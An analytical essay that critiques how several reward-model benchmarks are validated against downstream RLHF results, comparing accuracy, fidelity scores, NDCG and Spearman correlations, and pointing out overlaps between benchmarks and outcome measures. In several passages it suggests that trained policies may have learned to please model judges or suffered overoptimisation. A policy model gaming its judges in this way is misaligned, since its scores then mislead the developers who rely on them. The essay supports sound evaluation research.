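Accuracy alone can miss differences between reward models that matter in training. On HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, RRM-32B was 74.7% accurate and Qwen3-14B was 74.1% accurate. Their accuracies were just as close on pairs from RewardBench 2 and PPE. But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had a bad rationale, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's, so their fidelity scores were 30.6 and 44.5. When each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on downstream tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

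Across all the reward models compared, apparently seven, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with the policies' average results at 0.366, and the fidelity score correlated with them at 0.947. The 95% intervals overlap (about −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity), but the difference is large enough to justify further examination.

Gemini 3 Pro graded the rationales by comparing each one with a reference that it had also produced. For HelpSteer3, it merged the written comments of several human annotators into a reference. For the other two benchmarks, it was given the correct label and wrote a justification. When Gemini 3 Pro was itself evaluated, it had the lowest rate of bad rationales on all three benchmarks, with 1.6% on the PPE pairs. It had an advantage because its rationales were compared with its own references, though it may also be the best reasoner of the group.

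The researchers checked the grading against human judgments on 53 cases and found close agreement, with an F1 score of 0.90. But the people compared each rationale with the same reference, so this tests only the grading. The HelpSteer3 result is more reassuring, because the references there draw on human comments and the correlation is still about as high as on the benchmarks where Gemini wrote the references from the label (0.924 and 0.963).

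*Who scored the policies?* The outcome is an average of eight tests. Five have checkable answers, and the other three (WildBench, Arena-Hard-v2 and MultiChallenge) use model judges. The paper doesn't name these judges when it describes the experiment. If one was a Gemini model, the benchmark and the outcome measure shared a grader.

The paper gives full results for every policy except the one trained with RRM-32B. The correlations below use the HelpSteer3 scores for the other six.

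| Outcome | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| All eight tests | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Three tests with model judges | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Five checkable tests | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Excluding RRM-32B narrows the gap from 0.366 versus 0.947 to 0.81 versus 0.90. So the case against plain accuracy rests largely on one real failure, the collapse of RRM-32B's policy, which the fidelity score predicted and accuracy did not.

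The fidelity score's remaining advantage comes from the tests with model judges. On the checkable tests it does no better than accuracy, though six policies are far too few to show which of the two is better. All six policies scored below the untrained Qwen3-8B on the average of the five checkable tests, but 12 to 22 points above it on the average of the three judged tests.

That pattern could mean that training improved conversation but made maths and code slightly worse, which is how the researchers interpret it. It could also mean that the policies learned to produce responses that model judges score highly. Length is an unlikely explanation, because responses much longer than a reference answer automatically received the lowest reward, but tone and layout remain possible explanations.

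Two of the reward models were also trained with the method the paper introduces, which rewards a model for agreeing with Gemini's reference rationales. Their high fidelity scores are expected, since they were trained on that criterion. A stronger test would use reward models from other developers, several reward models that fail the way RRM-32B did, and a named judge from a model family unrelated to Gemini.

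### When the statistics disagree

*Personalized RewardBench* reports four statistics for each validation. For best-of-N sampling, the normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure of ranking quality from search engine research, is 0.92, while the Spearman correlation for the same data is 0.26. Both figures are correct, and the results for the six reward models show how they can differ so much.

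| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Rank | Best-of-N result | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 1 | 0.2261 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 2 | 0.1871 | 5 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 3 | 0.1904 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 4 | 0.1895 | 4 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 5 | 0.1793 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 6 | 0.2193 | 2 |

NDCG gives each reward model a value based on its downstream rank. With six models, the values from best to worst are 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. It divides each value by a discount that is larger for models the benchmark ranks lower, then adds up the results. The final score is this total divided by the total for a perfect ordering.

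A perfect ranking totals 94.6, of which the top reward model contributes 63. A benchmark that ranks that model first therefore scores at least 0.90, even if it puts the other five in reverse order. A random ordering averages 0.70. So the 0.92 shows little more than that the benchmark ranked the best reward model first, which a random ordering would do one time in six.

The Spearman coefficient gives equal weight to all six positions. A random ordering would reach 0.26 or more about a third of the time. The Pearson correlation, which the paper doesn't report, is −0.27 for the averages in the table. The sign changes because InternLM2-1.8B is far behind on the benchmark, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but second in both the best-of-N and PPO results. A developer who used the benchmark to filter out weak reward models would have discarded one of the two that performed best downstream.

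The researchers chose NDCG to find the single best reward model, and it is a reasonable choice if that is the only aim. With six candidates, it can't support their broader claim that the benchmark reliably orders reward models across the whole range of quality. They also report narrow confidence intervals to show that the rankings are robust. Those intervals show how precisely they measured each reward model, using roughly 1,000 pairs in each of three subject areas, but not how much the correlation would change with six different reward models.

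The benchmark and the outcome measure overlap by design. In each benchmark pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy a list of things a particular user wants and the other to avoid them. The policies then answered the same questions, and Qwen2.5-32B judged the answers against the same lists. Reusing the lists is defensible because they define what it means to satisfy the user, but the questions didn't have to be reused, and new ones would show whether the ranking holds outside the benchmark's own questions.

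Qwen's judgments agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark pairs. But people had rated the two responses in each pair at about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 on the user's list, so almost any competent judge would have agreed. Choosing among 16 answers from the same half-billion-parameter policy is a harder task.

Most reward models in the benchmark's main comparison, including these six, also receive no information about the user, so they can only favour answers that suit people generally. The downstream differences between them may reflect general helpfulness more than personalisation. The PPO runs used no drift penalty, and two of the six policies scored below the untrained model, so overoptimisation may have affected the downstream ranking.

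### An outcome measure that compares wording

*PRMB*, the benchmark for counselling dialogue, has a different weakness. Its outcome measure, BERTScore, compares each reply with a counsellor's reference reply. This is better than counting shared words because it also credits similar meaning, but a reply that takes a different and equally helpful approach will get a low score. A reply can also score well because it closely resembles the reference, yet contain a sentence that would harm the client.

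A high correlation would show that reward models with better benchmark scores lead to replies more like the references. It would be weaker evidence still if the benchmark's preferred responses came from the same collection as the references, because a reward model could then do well on both by favouring that collection's phrasing. To test for this, a team could have counsellors rate a sample of the replies without seeing the references, and could also add a control reward that favours typical counselling phrases whatever the client has written.

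### What each claim supports

| Claim | Outcome measure | Overlap | Strongest conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 gives a rough signal of PPO results | Average of nine tests | Tulu data and lineage, for some reward models | A very low score is a warning; among decent reward models, matching the policy matters more than the score |
| RM-Bench "strongly correlates" with policy performance | Six tests of maths, code and safety; Arena-Hard for style | XSTest prompts, HumanEval problems, and the definition of style | A positive relationship is plausible, but four reward models can't establish it |
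| The fidelity score in *R-Align* predicts RLHF results better than accuracy | Five checkable tests and three with unnamed model judges | Gemini wrote the references and graded the rationales; possibly the judges too | Equal accuracy can hide a serious difference between reward models, and checking rationales caught one such case |
| *Personalized RewardBench* predicts best-of-N and PPO results | A model judge with a list of each user's wants | The same questions and lists | It identified the best of six reward models, but ranked the second best last |
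| *PRMB* ranks reward models for counselling | Similarity to reference replies | Possibly the source of the replies | Higher-ranked reward models may lead to replies that resemble the references more closely |
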